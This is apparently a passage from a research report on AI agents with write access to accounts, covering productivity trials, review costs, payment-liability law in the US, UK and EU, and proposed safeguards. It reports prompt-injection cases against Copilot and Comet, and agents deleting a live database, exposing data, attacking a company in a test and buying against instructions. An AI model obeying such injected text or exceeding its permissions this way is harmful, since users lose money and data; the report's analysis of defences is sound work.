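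Some studies of programmers found no gain or a loss. In early 2025, a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. METR (2026) now thinks that AI probably speeds developers up, but calls its newer data "only very weak evidence" of how much. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

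Workers' own estimates are higher. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers had previously overestimated their gains.

### An agent that acts under supervision

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a randomised test at Alibaba of an agent that dealt with customers itself. In August 2024, the company divided 647 customer service workers on its shopping site Taobao into two groups. In one group, the agent handled standard enquiries while a worker supervised and could take over. In the other, people handled every chat. One of the paper's five authors works for Alibaba.

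Chats that the agent was eligible to handle became 16.8% shorter on average, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Customers were no more likely to come back within a week about the same issue. Fewer than one chat in ten was eligible, so the average length of all chats fell by only 3.2%.

These averages hide large differences. Wang and colleagues matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a person had handled from start to finish:

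| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Length | Customer rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished without a takeover | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 points lower | No clear difference |
| Monitor flagged a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Monitor flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 points lower | 6 percentage points more |
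| Worker stepped in before any flag | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 points lower | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) |

All of the time saved came from the 35% of chats in which no worker took over. In the rest, customers spent longer than those who dealt with a person from the start. The monitor usually detected frustration late in a chat. Workers who took over at that point had a harder job and did it less well, writing fewer messages and offering fewer solutions.

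Chat length does not measure the worker's effort, since someone still had to supervise the agent. But the supervisors gave more attention to their other chats, which became 1.8% shorter and received slightly higher ratings. The agent followed Alibaba's standard procedures inside one customer service system, so its gains did not require broad access to anyone's accounts. Newer models might need fewer takeovers than this one did in 2024.

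Earlier that year, Alibaba had tested an AI assistant for 5,940 of its newer customer service workers, as *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes. The two trials involved different workers and different chats, so comparing them would not show the value of letting the AI act alone.

### Reviewing exceptions or approving everything

*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) comes closest to comparing different levels of human approval. It draws on interviews with executives and project leaders about 51 successful AI deployments. The median productivity gain was 71% where AI did at least 80% of the work alone and people reviewed only the exceptions, compared with 30% where a person approved every output.

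The two groups did different work, so the 41-point gap does not measure the gain from dropping approval. Firms mostly gave AI more freedom in high-volume work where mistakes were recoverable, and required approval in regulated or high-stakes work. Some uses that required approval also had larger gains than some that did not. The average gain was 80% in field service and 66% in clinical documentation, both with approval, compared with 50% in claims processing, where people reviewed only exceptions.

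Most of the figures come from the firms themselves, and Pereira and colleagues deliberately left out deployments that failed. Even among the successes, 61% followed at least one failed attempt. A firm deciding whether to start should therefore expect less than the median gain.

One food delivery company told the researchers that agents fully handled 90% to 95% of complaints such as missing orders. Letting agents act alone makes sense there, because a wrong decision usually costs about as much as a meal. A similar success rate would be much less reassuring for transfers from a savings account.

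### The time people spend checking

An agent's speed can overstate the time it saves if a person has to check its work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compares agents and people on the same tasks from a wide range of computer-based occupations. The agents finished 88% to 97% faster and cost over 90% less, but their work was of lower quality, and they sometimes made up information or misused their tools. Suppose an agent completes a one-hour task in five minutes, and a person then needs 40 minutes to find what it made up. The saving is 15 minutes, or 25%, compared with 92% if no checking were needed.

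For a task that an owner repeats often, the net time saved per task is:

time saved = h − s − r − qk

Here h is the time the task takes by hand, s the time to instruct the agent, r the time to review its work, q the share of cases that need correction, and k the time each correction takes. In an invented example, paying an invoice takes six minutes by hand, instructing the agent takes one minute, and reviewing the payment takes two. One payment in ten needs a correction that takes ten minutes. The agent then saves 6 − 1 − 2 − (0.1 × 10) = 2 minutes per invoice on average.

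If the owner stopped reviewing and correcting payments, the saving would rise to five minutes per invoice. With 20 invoices a month, that would free an extra hour, worth $40 if the owner values time at $40 an hour. But two wrong payments a month would go out, so dropping the review would be worthwhile only if they cost less than $20 each on average. Unlike the earlier break-even formula, which values the whole agent, this calculation values only letting it pay without approval, which is the access in dispute.

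Few studies measure all of these terms. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, used data from the AI company Perplexity to compare its agent with its search product on nearly identical requests. They estimate that the agent cut the time per task from 269 minutes to 36, including the time a person spends setting goals and reviewing the result. But Perplexity could not observe how long people took to do the work by hand, so the 269 minutes is also an estimate. As PPC Land points out, three of the four authors work for Perplexity.

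Firms also spend time checking an AI system's work before the system is ready. Pereira and colleagues describe a logistics company that receives more than 100,000 repair invoices a year. While the company was developing a system to process them, its experts reviewed thousands of AI outputs on top of their normal jobs and explained every mistake. A study that measures time only after launch would not count this work.

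Supervising agents can also take up people's free time, which office software does not record. Goldman repeats an investor's story about a friend who left a party early to get back to his agents. Whitehead, the AI operations consultant, told Goldman that some people trust agents too much and have to clean up afterwards, while others check every output and wonder why AI feels like more work.

### What broad write access adds

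None of these studies isolates the added value of broad write access. To do so, researchers would have to give the same agent different permissions in similar accounts and compare the results. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a trial registered by researchers at Harvard Business School, comes closer by testing how the design and governance of agents affect quality and productivity in a large company.

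A suitable trial would randomly assign account owners to three groups, all with the same agent and similar tasks:

| Group | What the agent may do | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Read accounts and prepare messages, orders and payments | Sends or submits everything |
| Approval | Also send, buy and pay | Confirms each of these actions |
| Acting alone | Send, buy and pay within a spending cap | Reviews exceptions |

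Comparing the first two groups would show what write access adds when a person still approves each action. The last two groups would show what owners gain and lose when they no longer give that approval. Researchers would count all the time owners spent instructing the agent, checking its work and fixing its mistakes. Independent auditors would compare the agent's actions with bank and email providers' records, because owners would not notice every failure. The auditors would also need to ask recipients about harm. The organisers should refund any losses.

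Time savings would show up quickly, but failures would take longer to measure. Each group would need about 23,500 actions to distinguish a harmful-action rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the difference. A hundred owners whose agents each took 1,000 actions a month would produce that many in about a week. But failures cluster in particular accounts and tasks, so the trial would need more owners and more time. Large losses are much harder to study. Each group would need about 2.35 million actions to distinguish one large loss per 100,000 actions from two.

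### Benefits to consumers

Most evidence about personal agents comes from companies and enthusiasts. According to Goldman, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that he wakes up to find that his agent has done eight hours of work, including organising files, drafting project plans and booking travel. His account shows what one keen user values, but not how long he would have spent on the same work, how much of it he needed, or how much he had to correct.

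Meta's shopping figures similarly don't show whether users benefited. A person who spends $200 through Muse may have saved an hour and found a better price, or may have bought something they didn't need. Researchers could test this by giving an agent to some people and not others, then comparing prices paid, returns, late fees and time spent.

Stated preferences also don't measure benefits, but they suggest what people would miss. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 people in the United States about delegating everyday and work tasks to AI. People who expected to save money preferred more automation, while those who worried about losing personal fulfilment preferred less. In their written answers, respondents favoured letting AI do much of a task while a person kept oversight, approval or the final decision. An agent that waits for approval would give people with this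 preference much of what they want.

Averages may understate how much agents help some disabled and older people. Someone who cannot easily use a bank's website gains little from an agent that fills in a payment form but leaves them to submit it there. An agent with write access may let that person pay a bill without asking a relative for help. The workplace trials did not set out to measure this benefit. A good study would compare agents with the help people have now, including from relatives and carers, and would record independence as well as time. It would also test whether participants could read and understand the approval prompts, because a prompt does not protect a blind user whose screen reader cannot read it.

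### A fair comparison with human error

People are far from perfect at the work that agents might take over. In the Taobao data, where people handled nearly all of the chats, 43% of customers came back about the same issue within a week. In the randomised comparison, customers with eligible enquiries returned about as often with the agent as without it. Without that comparison, a 43% return rate for the agent might look like a serious failure.

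The productivity trials do not provide a similar baseline for the most worrying mistakes. Dillon and colleagues measured time spent on email but did not see the content of anyone's work, so they could not tell whether Copilot led people to send more or fewer messages to the wrong person. The study by He and colleagues cannot compare outages caused by people with outages caused by AI because, as they acknowledge, its measures miss incidents.

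Totals for misdirected payments, misaddressed emails or outages caused by staff would not be enough either, because an error rate also requires the number of payments, emails or system changes that staff handled without a mistake. People and agents must also be compared on the same tasks. A bookkeeper who handles the unusual invoices that an agent hands over will probably make more mistakes per invoice than the agent, even if the bookkeeper is more accurate on every kind of invoice.

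The size of the losses matters as much as their number. Suppose a person misdirects one payment in 5,000, with an average loss of $200, while an agent misdirects one in 10,000, with an average loss of $1,000. The agent makes half as many mistakes, but its expected loss is 10 cents per payment, compared with 4 cents for the person. A spending limit that reduced the agent's average loss to $400 would make their expected losses equal.

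People and agents also need to be compared with the same safeguards. If a bank warns a person when the name on an account doesn't match the payee, but an agent dismisses the warning or never sees it, the comparison measures the effect of the warning as well as the agent. A company that wants to show its agent is safer than its customers should test both on the same bills, with the warning in place, and record how many minutes each customer spends checking.

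## What law and official guidance require

No law in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom deals specifically with purchases by agents, according to a November 2026 guide from Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants with payment disputes. General laws on payments and AI still apply, and some require monitoring, but none of the main ones requires a detector with a known miss rate before an agent gets account access. Most matter only after something has gone wrong, when they determine who pays.

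### A $2,000 payment to the wrong person

Suppose a US consumer stores a bank password with an agent and asks it to send $2,000 to the landlord. The agent picks another payee with a similar name, the bank makes the transfer, and the recipient keeps the money. The consumer notices the mistake the next morning and calls the bank.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and the rules that implement it, Regulation E, cover most electronic transfers from personal accounts and limit what a consumer can lose through an unauthorised one. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, gives the limit as $50 if the consumer reports the transfer within two days of discovering it and $500 if they report it within 60 days, with no limit after that. This consumer called in time, so the bank would bear at least $1,950 if the transfer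 counted as unauthorised.

The bank also has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, and it cannot make consumers bear more of the loss because they were careless. The *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau give the example of a person who writes their PIN on their debit card and still has the same protection.

Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. The misdirected rent seems to fit, because the consumer never agreed to pay that recipient and gained nothing. However, the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device (a card, code or other means of access). The exclusion applies until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer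 authorised.

The official commentary applies this to a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed, and makes the consumer "fully liable". If the consumer's brother had used the password and made the same mistake, the consumer would lose the whole $2,000.

This exception makes sense because a bank cannot see what a customer privately told a helper, and the customer chose the helper. The first reason also applies to agents. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panellists at a banking conference in November 2026 discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated, since a bank may see only what the agent spent. The second reason applies less well, because people know roughly how careful their brothers are but can rarely find out how often an agent's monitor misses a wrong payment.

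### Whether the exception covers software

Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A court could treat the agent's vendor as the person who received the password. The consumer would then pay for the loss, as if they had given the password to a brother. The court could instead treat the agent as the consumer's own tool, like a browser that fills in a form. The consumer would then have initiated the transfer, so it would not count as unauthorised, and the consumer would again pay.

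By definition, an unauthorised transfer must also be initiated by a "person other than the consumer", so arguing that software is not a person does not alone help the consumer. To win, the consumer would have to show that such a person initiated the transfer and had not been given the password. Muse's design might matter here because passwords stay on the user's own virtual machine, and a lawyer could argue that Meta initiated a transfer without ever receiving the password. That argument is untested, and Chargeflow notes that regulators have not applied the authority test to AI agents.

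Lawyers disagree about how settled the law is. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), from a law firm with many financial technology clients, calls the dispute between user and bank largely settled, because the law presumes that a transfer is authorised if the consumer supplied the credentials. The Consumer Bankers Association treats the question as open. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe. The wording of the exception favours the bank in the rent case, but a ruling that it does not cover software would move most of the loss to the bank.

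The consumer might also argue that the transfer was "incorrect", which the CFPB lists as a type of error alongside an unauthorised transfer. A bank that finds an error must correct it within one business day. But in this case the bank sent the money where the payment order directed, so the consumer cannot currently count on this rule. The National Consumer Law Center (2025), which represents low-income consumers, has called for a clarification that the error procedures apply when a consumer gets the amount or recipient wrong.

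### Fraud, business accounts and other variations

According to the CFPB, a consumer who is tricked into revealing a password has not furnished it, and so is still protected. The consumer is also protected if a hacker steals the password from a company the consumer shared it with and uses it to move money. The same rule would probably apply if a thief took the password from an agent's storage.

Prompt injection is harder to classify because the attacker doesn't need to steal the password. If a forged invoice causes the agent to pay a thief, the agent sent the money using valid access. The Consumer Bankers Association asks who would bear the loss if someone compromised an agent, but doesn't answer. The consumer's protection could therefore depend on whether the attacker took the password or manipulated the software that held it.

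The table assumes that the consumer reports every loss within two days.

| Version of the case | Likely result under US law | Consumer's or owner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses the stored password and picks the wrong payee | Exception probably applies | $2,000 |
| Same, but the consumer had already told the bank that the agent's transfers were no longer authorised | Unauthorised transfer | Up to $50 |
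| Thief steals the password from the agent's storage and sends the money | Unauthorised transfer | Up to $50 |
| Agent pays a thief's forged invoice | Unsettled | Up to $50, or $2,000 |
| Agent pays the wrong payee from a business account | Binding if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith | $2,000 |
| Agent buys a laptop by credit card and the shop never delivers it | Consumer can dispute the purchase | Possibly nothing |

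Given the second row, a consumer who no longer trusts an agent should also notify the bank and change the password, because disconnecting the agent in its own settings does not notify the bank.

Regulation E does not cover the business account of the small firm in the earlier invoice example, because it applies only to accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. State law, under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, governs business payment orders and wire transfers. Goodwin explains that a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and that an order which passes it generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. An agent with a valid password and code would pass the procedure, so its orders would generally bind the firm.

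### Banks' new terms

Banks have started to set their own terms for AI agents. Wells Fargo changed its online terms on 24 November 2026, and its notice *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* lists third-party AI tools among the main changes. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the agreement as treating an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". The agreement also makes customers solely responsible for monitoring their agents, although they have the fewest means of detecting failures.

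The clause in Wells Fargo's terms may have less legal force than it appears to. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, no agreement can waive a consumer's rights, and the CFPB regards an attempt to do so as a violation. The clause therefore could not make a consumer pay for an agent's transfer that a court found to be unauthorised. If the exception for furnished access applied, the consumer would have to pay even without the clause. The clause probably matters more for business customers, whom the new terms also cover but the Act does not protect.

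California is examining whether large banks are unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) reports that major US banks are detecting third-party agents in customers' accounts and removing them. Being able to detect an agent does not mean a bank can detect its mistakes, and the customer may have given the removed agent access.

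### Monitoring that US banks already have to do

The Bank Secrecy Act requires US banks to monitor accounts for signs of crime and to report suspicious transactions above a threshold. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), in a letter to members of Congress, points out that no law requires a bank to freeze a suspicious payment or close the account. A bank can therefore meet its duty by filing a report after the money has gone. A $2,000 payment to someone with a name like the landlord's would probably not look suspicious anyway.

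The same letter gives some idea of how many false alarms this kind of monitoring produces. A sample of the largest banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Law enforcement gave feedback on a median of 4% of those reports, though reports without feedback may still have been useful.

False alarms in banking can harm customers much more than having to dismiss a prompt. In 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people whose accounts it had wrongly frozen or closed, largely because of an automated fraud detector. A law that required banks to stop every doubtful payment by an agent could leave some customers unable to pay their rent.

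### Credit cards and chargebacks

Consumers generally have more room to dispute a credit card purchase. Regulation Z, which governs consumer credit, lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some people who just dislike what an agent bought to claim a delivery problem. The merchant would usually bear the loss through a chargeback, which reverses the card payment.

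Regulation Z limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised card use to $50, and the large card networks voluntarily reduce it to zero. But a payment is authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority can exist when the cardholder's conduct makes it reasonable for others to believe that someone may act for them. A purchase by an AI agent with a stored card could therefore count as authorised, even if the agent bought the wrong laptop.

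The card networks also set conditions for companies whose agents make payments. According to Goodwin, Visa's rules require such a company to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. These rules bind companies by contract and come closer than most laws to a precondition for letting agents spend. But in Goodwin's account, they do not require the company to measure how many bad purchases its checks miss.

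According to Chargeflow, Visa's newer rules, dated 24 October 2026, make the cardholder responsible for what an agent provider does and add no new way to dispute it. In the Worldpay article *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Suresh finds that who bears a disputed loss is still largely undecided, even though Visa, Mastercard and American Express all have frameworks for agents.

Consumers could lose even these protections if agents pay in other ways. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may seek lower fees by using stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, or other systems outside the card networks. Banks earn fees from cards, so they have an interest in making this warning, but the concern is reasonable. An agent told to find the cheapest way to pay might save its owner 2% but give up the right to a refund.

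### Claims against the vendor

A consumer who cannot recover the $2,000 from the bank could try the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin considers this the main unsettled question. No statute resolves it, so courts would look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all the user's stated limits but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. A sensible assistant would not have booked such a short layover, even though the user never ruled it out.

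Records could decide such a case, but the vendor usually has more complete records than the consumer, who may have to rely on evidence the vendor controls.

Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many consumers would sue over small losses, because legal costs can exceed the loss and most online services require arbitration and bar class actions. Meta's terms already hold users responsible for what Muse does. If consumers absorb most small losses, a vendor has less financial reason to reduce the share of failures its detector misses, even though only the vendor can do so.

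Two government actions might establish broader duties. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging inadequate safeguards after OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test. A ruling could help settle whether developers must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable failures. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic covers their safeguards, and the commission could use its powers over unfair or deceptive practices to penalise a company that promised more protection than it provided. Neither action concerns a customer's misdirected payment, so the rent case may remain as uncertain as it is now.

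### The same payment in Britain and Europe

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, liability for a payment depends first on whether the payer consented to it. If someone makes an unauthorised payment with lost or stolen credentials, the payer generally loses no more than £35, but a payer who was grossly negligent with the credentials can bear the full loss. If the payment order contains the wrong account number, a bank that followed it is not liable for the mistake, although it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. A British consumer whose agent entered the wrong details would therefore get help recovering the money but no guaranteed refund.

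British and European rules are more likely to require a person to approve an agent's payment. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, strong customer authentication requires at least two independent proofs, drawn from something the account holder knows, something they have and something they are. In the EU, the approval of an online payment must also be tied to its amount and payee. A consumer who has to confirm a payment on their phone has a chance to stop it if the payee's name is unfamiliar.

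This works like a compulsory approval prompt, although lawmakers designed it to prevent fraud. It has exemptions, such as for payees the customer has marked as trusted. It can also fail if the agent controls both proofs. An agent with the saved password and access to the phone's notifications might read a security code as easily as Muse read a message from Signal.

In March 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said it was considering whether payment rules needed to change to support agents, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026). Chargeflow expects the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act to be the first law written for purchases by agents.

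The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows people to claim for destroyed personal data if a defective product caused the damage, but it does not cover purely financial losses. An agent's maker could therefore owe a consumer compensation for lost family photographs but not, under this directive, for a rent payment sent to the wrong account.

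### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general requirement for detection. It covers systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, notice anomalies and unexpected behaviour, and intervene or stop them. The systems must also log events automatically, and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months.

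The Act classifies AI systems mainly by what people use them for. An agent that pays household bills or answers email is not on the high-risk list merely because it has account access, but a bank that used a similar agent to decide who gets a loan would have to meet the high-risk requirements. However, the risk from an agent also depends heavily on its permissions, and one agent can do many different jobs in a day.

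The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but EU institutions moved to postpone them until December 2027 for the listed uses. Even then, the Act sets no limit on the share of failures a monitor may miss. A firm whose monitor catches 30% of failures and a firm whose monitor catches 97% could both claim to have oversight, and a regulator or court would have to decide which was effective. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that regulators assume a capacity to monitor agents that does not yet exist in mature form at the scale of current use.

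### Guidance and restrictions elsewhere

Most official documents written specifically about agents are advice. The table compares them with the binding rules.

| Rule or guidance | Does it bind? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation E | Yes, on banks and some payment firms | Investigation and refunds after unauthorised transfers |
| US Bank Secrecy Act | Yes, on banks | Detection and reporting of suspected crime |
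| Visa's rules for agent payments | By contract | Verified instructions, limits and records |
| EU and UK customer authentication | Yes, on payment firms | Proof of identity, often with the customer's approval |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems, once the duties apply | Human oversight, ability to notice anomalies, records |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No | Limits, human approval, testing and monitoring |
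| US, UK and allied cybersecurity guidance | No | Limits on access, monitoring and records |
| NIST's work on agents | No | Voluntary standards, still in development |
| China's restrictions on OpenClaw | Yes, on the bodies that receive them | Limits on installing the agent |

Singapore's framework, published in January 2026, advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and data before deployment, identify points where a person must approve an action, such as an irreversible one, and monitor the agent after release. These recommendations resemble the factors that Partnership on AI proposed. Companies are not legally required to follow the framework.

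The cybersecurity agencies put more emphasis on limiting access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advises them to restrict what a system can do if an attack succeeds.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for agents' security and identity. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) describes NIST's plans for talks in April 2026 on these standards and barriers to adoption, and argues that existing laws could slow agents' use in commerce. NIST's standards are voluntary, but contracts, insurers and courts can give them practical force. If companies reported miss rates in a standard way, customers could compare agents before choosing one.

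In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association found that US federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on payments by AI agents, and it expected no immediate change. The National Consumer Law Center says existing consumer law applies whether or not a company uses AI. It opposes "safe harbors", which would protect companies from liability, because they would shift the cost of misconduct to the people it harms.

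China has gone furthest towards withholding access, at least in sensitive workplaces. In March 2026 its authorities restricted the use of the AI agent OpenClaw on office computers in government bodies and state-run companies, including large banks. The restrictions cover only that agent in those institutions, so they do not stop consumers from connecting agents to their own accounts.

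## Conditions proposed for release, and whether products meet them

No general law requires vendors to prove they can detect an agent's failures before releasing it. Most proposed conditions for giving an agent a particular kind of account access therefore come from researchers, campaigners and the vendors themselves. Some would improve detection, while others would limit the damage from undetected failures.

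### Human control, layered checks and shared records

Mitchell and colleagues make the strictest proposal, that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. At their highest level of autonomy, a model writes and runs new code, which is easy to recognise but a poor measure of the risk to an account. A ban at that level would rule out a coding agent in a sealed test environment but permit one that could empty a bank account using only ready-made payment tools. Their preference for semi-autonomous systems is more useful, because a vendor could turn it into a list of actions that need a person's approval.

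Partnership on AI would instead require more failure detection when the stakes are higher, the agent's actions are harder to reverse, or the agent can do more. Each of its layered checks would catch a different error in paying the printer's invoice. A check before the payment could compare the account number with the last one used. A check during the payment could confirm that the amount on the form matches the invoice. Only a check across steps would detect that the agent had already paid the same invoice on Monday. Partnership on AI leaves open whether market and policy incentives will support such monitoring. One obstacle is that the vendor pays for monitoring, while its customers bear most of the losses that monitoring would prevent.

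The computation needed for safety checks may be falling. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computation for one safety filter from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough check only on what the light one flagged. However, that filter screens for forbidden content rather than wrong payments, and any failure the light check misses never reaches the thorough one. If the light check missed 10% of failures and the thorough check missed 5% of the rest, together they would miss 14.5% of failures.

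Srikumar and Nguyen also want a shared format for agents' records, covering which model ran, which tools it used and what data it accessed, so that one monitor could work with many products. They mention an internal Meta agent that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Even with better records, people would still have to judge the alarms. In computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, 71% of staff in monitoring centres report burnout.

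Records of an email agent's work also contain other people's messages. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore want the format to include rules from the start on what companies log, who can see it and how long they keep it. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* calls on the industry to build in privacy from the start and give users adequate controls. The campaign group asks what happens to the data of a user's family and employer. These demands are reasonable, but a regulator would have to define "adequate" before anyone could test a product against them.

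### From reading to drafting to acting

Staged access lets an agent read first, then draft, and then act. OpenAI offers business administrators a version of this for apps connected to ChatGPT. Administrators can require ChatGPT to ask before reading or changing anything, let it read freely but ask before making changes, or also let it take low-risk actions without asking. OpenAI's workspace agents need human approval for write actions by default, according to its *Workspace agents security overview*, but the person who sets up an agent can change this.

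Such settings become a precondition only if the agent must perform reliably before it gets each new permission. Suppose an owner lets an agent send messages once it has produced 300 drafts in a row that needed no correction. By the earlier rule of thumb, probably fewer than about 1% of its drafts are faulty. This estimate holds only if the owner read all 300 drafts and later messages are similar. An owner who has read 300 replies to regular customers still knows little about how the agent would answer a lawyer's letter.

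An agent can also get worse after it has earned a permission. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) gives the example of an agent that staff built for the legal department of a large aerospace company. When someone asked how they would know if it had stopped working correctly, and who would be alerted, nobody could answer.

Levy and Berger propose a "readiness contract", a list of conditions that software checks on a schedule and after every relevant change. For an agent that pays bills, the contract might require it to read a sample invoice correctly, have an up-to-date list of payees and be able to alert its owner. If an important agent fails a check, the company can restrict its use until someone fixes the problem. Their prototype reached the expected conclusion in six scenarios, but they wrote those scenarios themselves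 and have not measured how many faults the prototype misses or how many false alarms it raises.

### Limits that reduce the need for detection

Under the rule of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions it needs for its current task. When OpenAI released an earlier agent in 2025, Sam Altman advised users to give it "the minimum access required to complete a task", The Decoder reported.

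Saved passwords make the advice hard to follow. Since 2 December 2026, a Dot has been able to use them to sign in to websites. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the owner approves the sign-in once, and the Dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the owner clears the browser's cookies. An owner who approves a sign-in so that the Dot can check a delivery date may also have enabled it to change the delivery address. Owners can limit which websites a Dot may open, but this setting does not restrict what the Dot does on those sites.

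Separating test and live databases protects the live one only if the agent's credentials don't work on both. The PocketOS agent was supposed to be working in a test copy when it deleted the live database. Separation also postpones some of the risk, because someone must eventually apply the agent's changes to the live system, where a command that looked harmless on 100 test records may do something different to a million real ones.

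When an agent only prepares drafts, a person takes the last step and has to spend time checking them. A spending cap needs no checking at the moment of payment, but the owner's worst loss is the cap multiplied by the number of periods before the owner notices a problem. A $500 monthly cap allows a loss of $1,500 if the owner checks the account only every three months. A $20 daily cap allows similar monthly spending, but an owner who checks every week can lose no more than $140.

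Delayed execution holds an action for a fixed time so that a slow detector, or the owner, can cancel it. A two-hour hold on the message containing Matt Robb's address would have given him a chance to stop it, if someone had told him about it. But a hold is useless if nobody reviews the action in time, and it makes an agent unsuitable for urgent work.

Backups that the agent cannot delete protect against data loss, including losses nobody foresaw. They must also be kept for longer than it takes to discover a failure. If a system keeps backups for only 30 days and the owner takes 40 days to notice that an agent has corrupted a ledger, every remaining copy contains the error.

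Srikumar and Nguyen object that people can set limits only for the failures they predict. This is a strong objection to lists of forbidden actions, but much weaker against caps and backups. A $500 cap on all payments limits the loss whether the cause is a forged invoice, a misplaced decimal point or something nobody has thought of. Private information can't be capped in a similar way, because one message can disclose all the important information.

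### Private data, text from strangers and a way out

To prevent leaks, Simon Willison says no single agent should combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker needs untrusted content to give the agent instructions, private data to steal, and outside communication to receive that data, so removing any one of the three stops the attack.

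Srikumar and Nguyen describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker email instructions to the assistant and have it send out a user's sensitive files, without the user clicking on anything. In another case, hidden text on a web page directed Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract login details.

A mailbox holds both private data and text from strangers, so the owner of an email agent can realistically remove only the outside connection, as the offline design in *Agentic Email* does. The agent writes drafts in plain text because formatting could hide instructions from the person reviewing the drafts.

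An agent that can read but not send email can still leak a secret if it has a web browser, by including the secret in a web address that it opens. Dots and Muse both have browsers, so either product can combine all three elements once its owner connects a mailbox, even as read-only.

The rule does not prevent ordinary mistakes, and an attacker could still use an email to get an offline agent with write access to delete files. Dividing the work between two agents can help if very little information passes between them. One could read invoices and pass on only an amount and an account number, which the other would use to prepare the payment. This would keep an instruction to forward the owner's password-reset emails from reaching the second agent, although a forged account number would still get through.

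### One purchase with a signed authorisation

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent company has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. The purchase went through because the agent still had a valid access token, perhaps from weeks earlier, and the instruction not to buy never left the agent company's system.

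A signed payment authorisation would send the user's limits to the shop. A digital signature lets others verify who issued a record and whether anyone has changed it since. In Luitel's design, the process has five steps:

1. The agent company turns the request into limits that software can enforce, such as searching for 15 minutes, buying nothing and giving no other agent the power to buy. The user sees and approves these limits.
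2. The company creates a record that ties the limits to the user's account, this particular agent and this task, and signs it.
3. A short-lived reference number for the task goes with every request the agent makes. It contains no name or account number.
4. At checkout, the shop verifies the signature and compares the purchase with the limits. Here it would refuse the order.
5. The shop records its decision and the outcome under the reference number. The payment service keeps the same number, and the agent company keeps the original instruction and the approved limits. The user gets a receipt explaining that the agent tried to buy a shirt and the shop blocked it.

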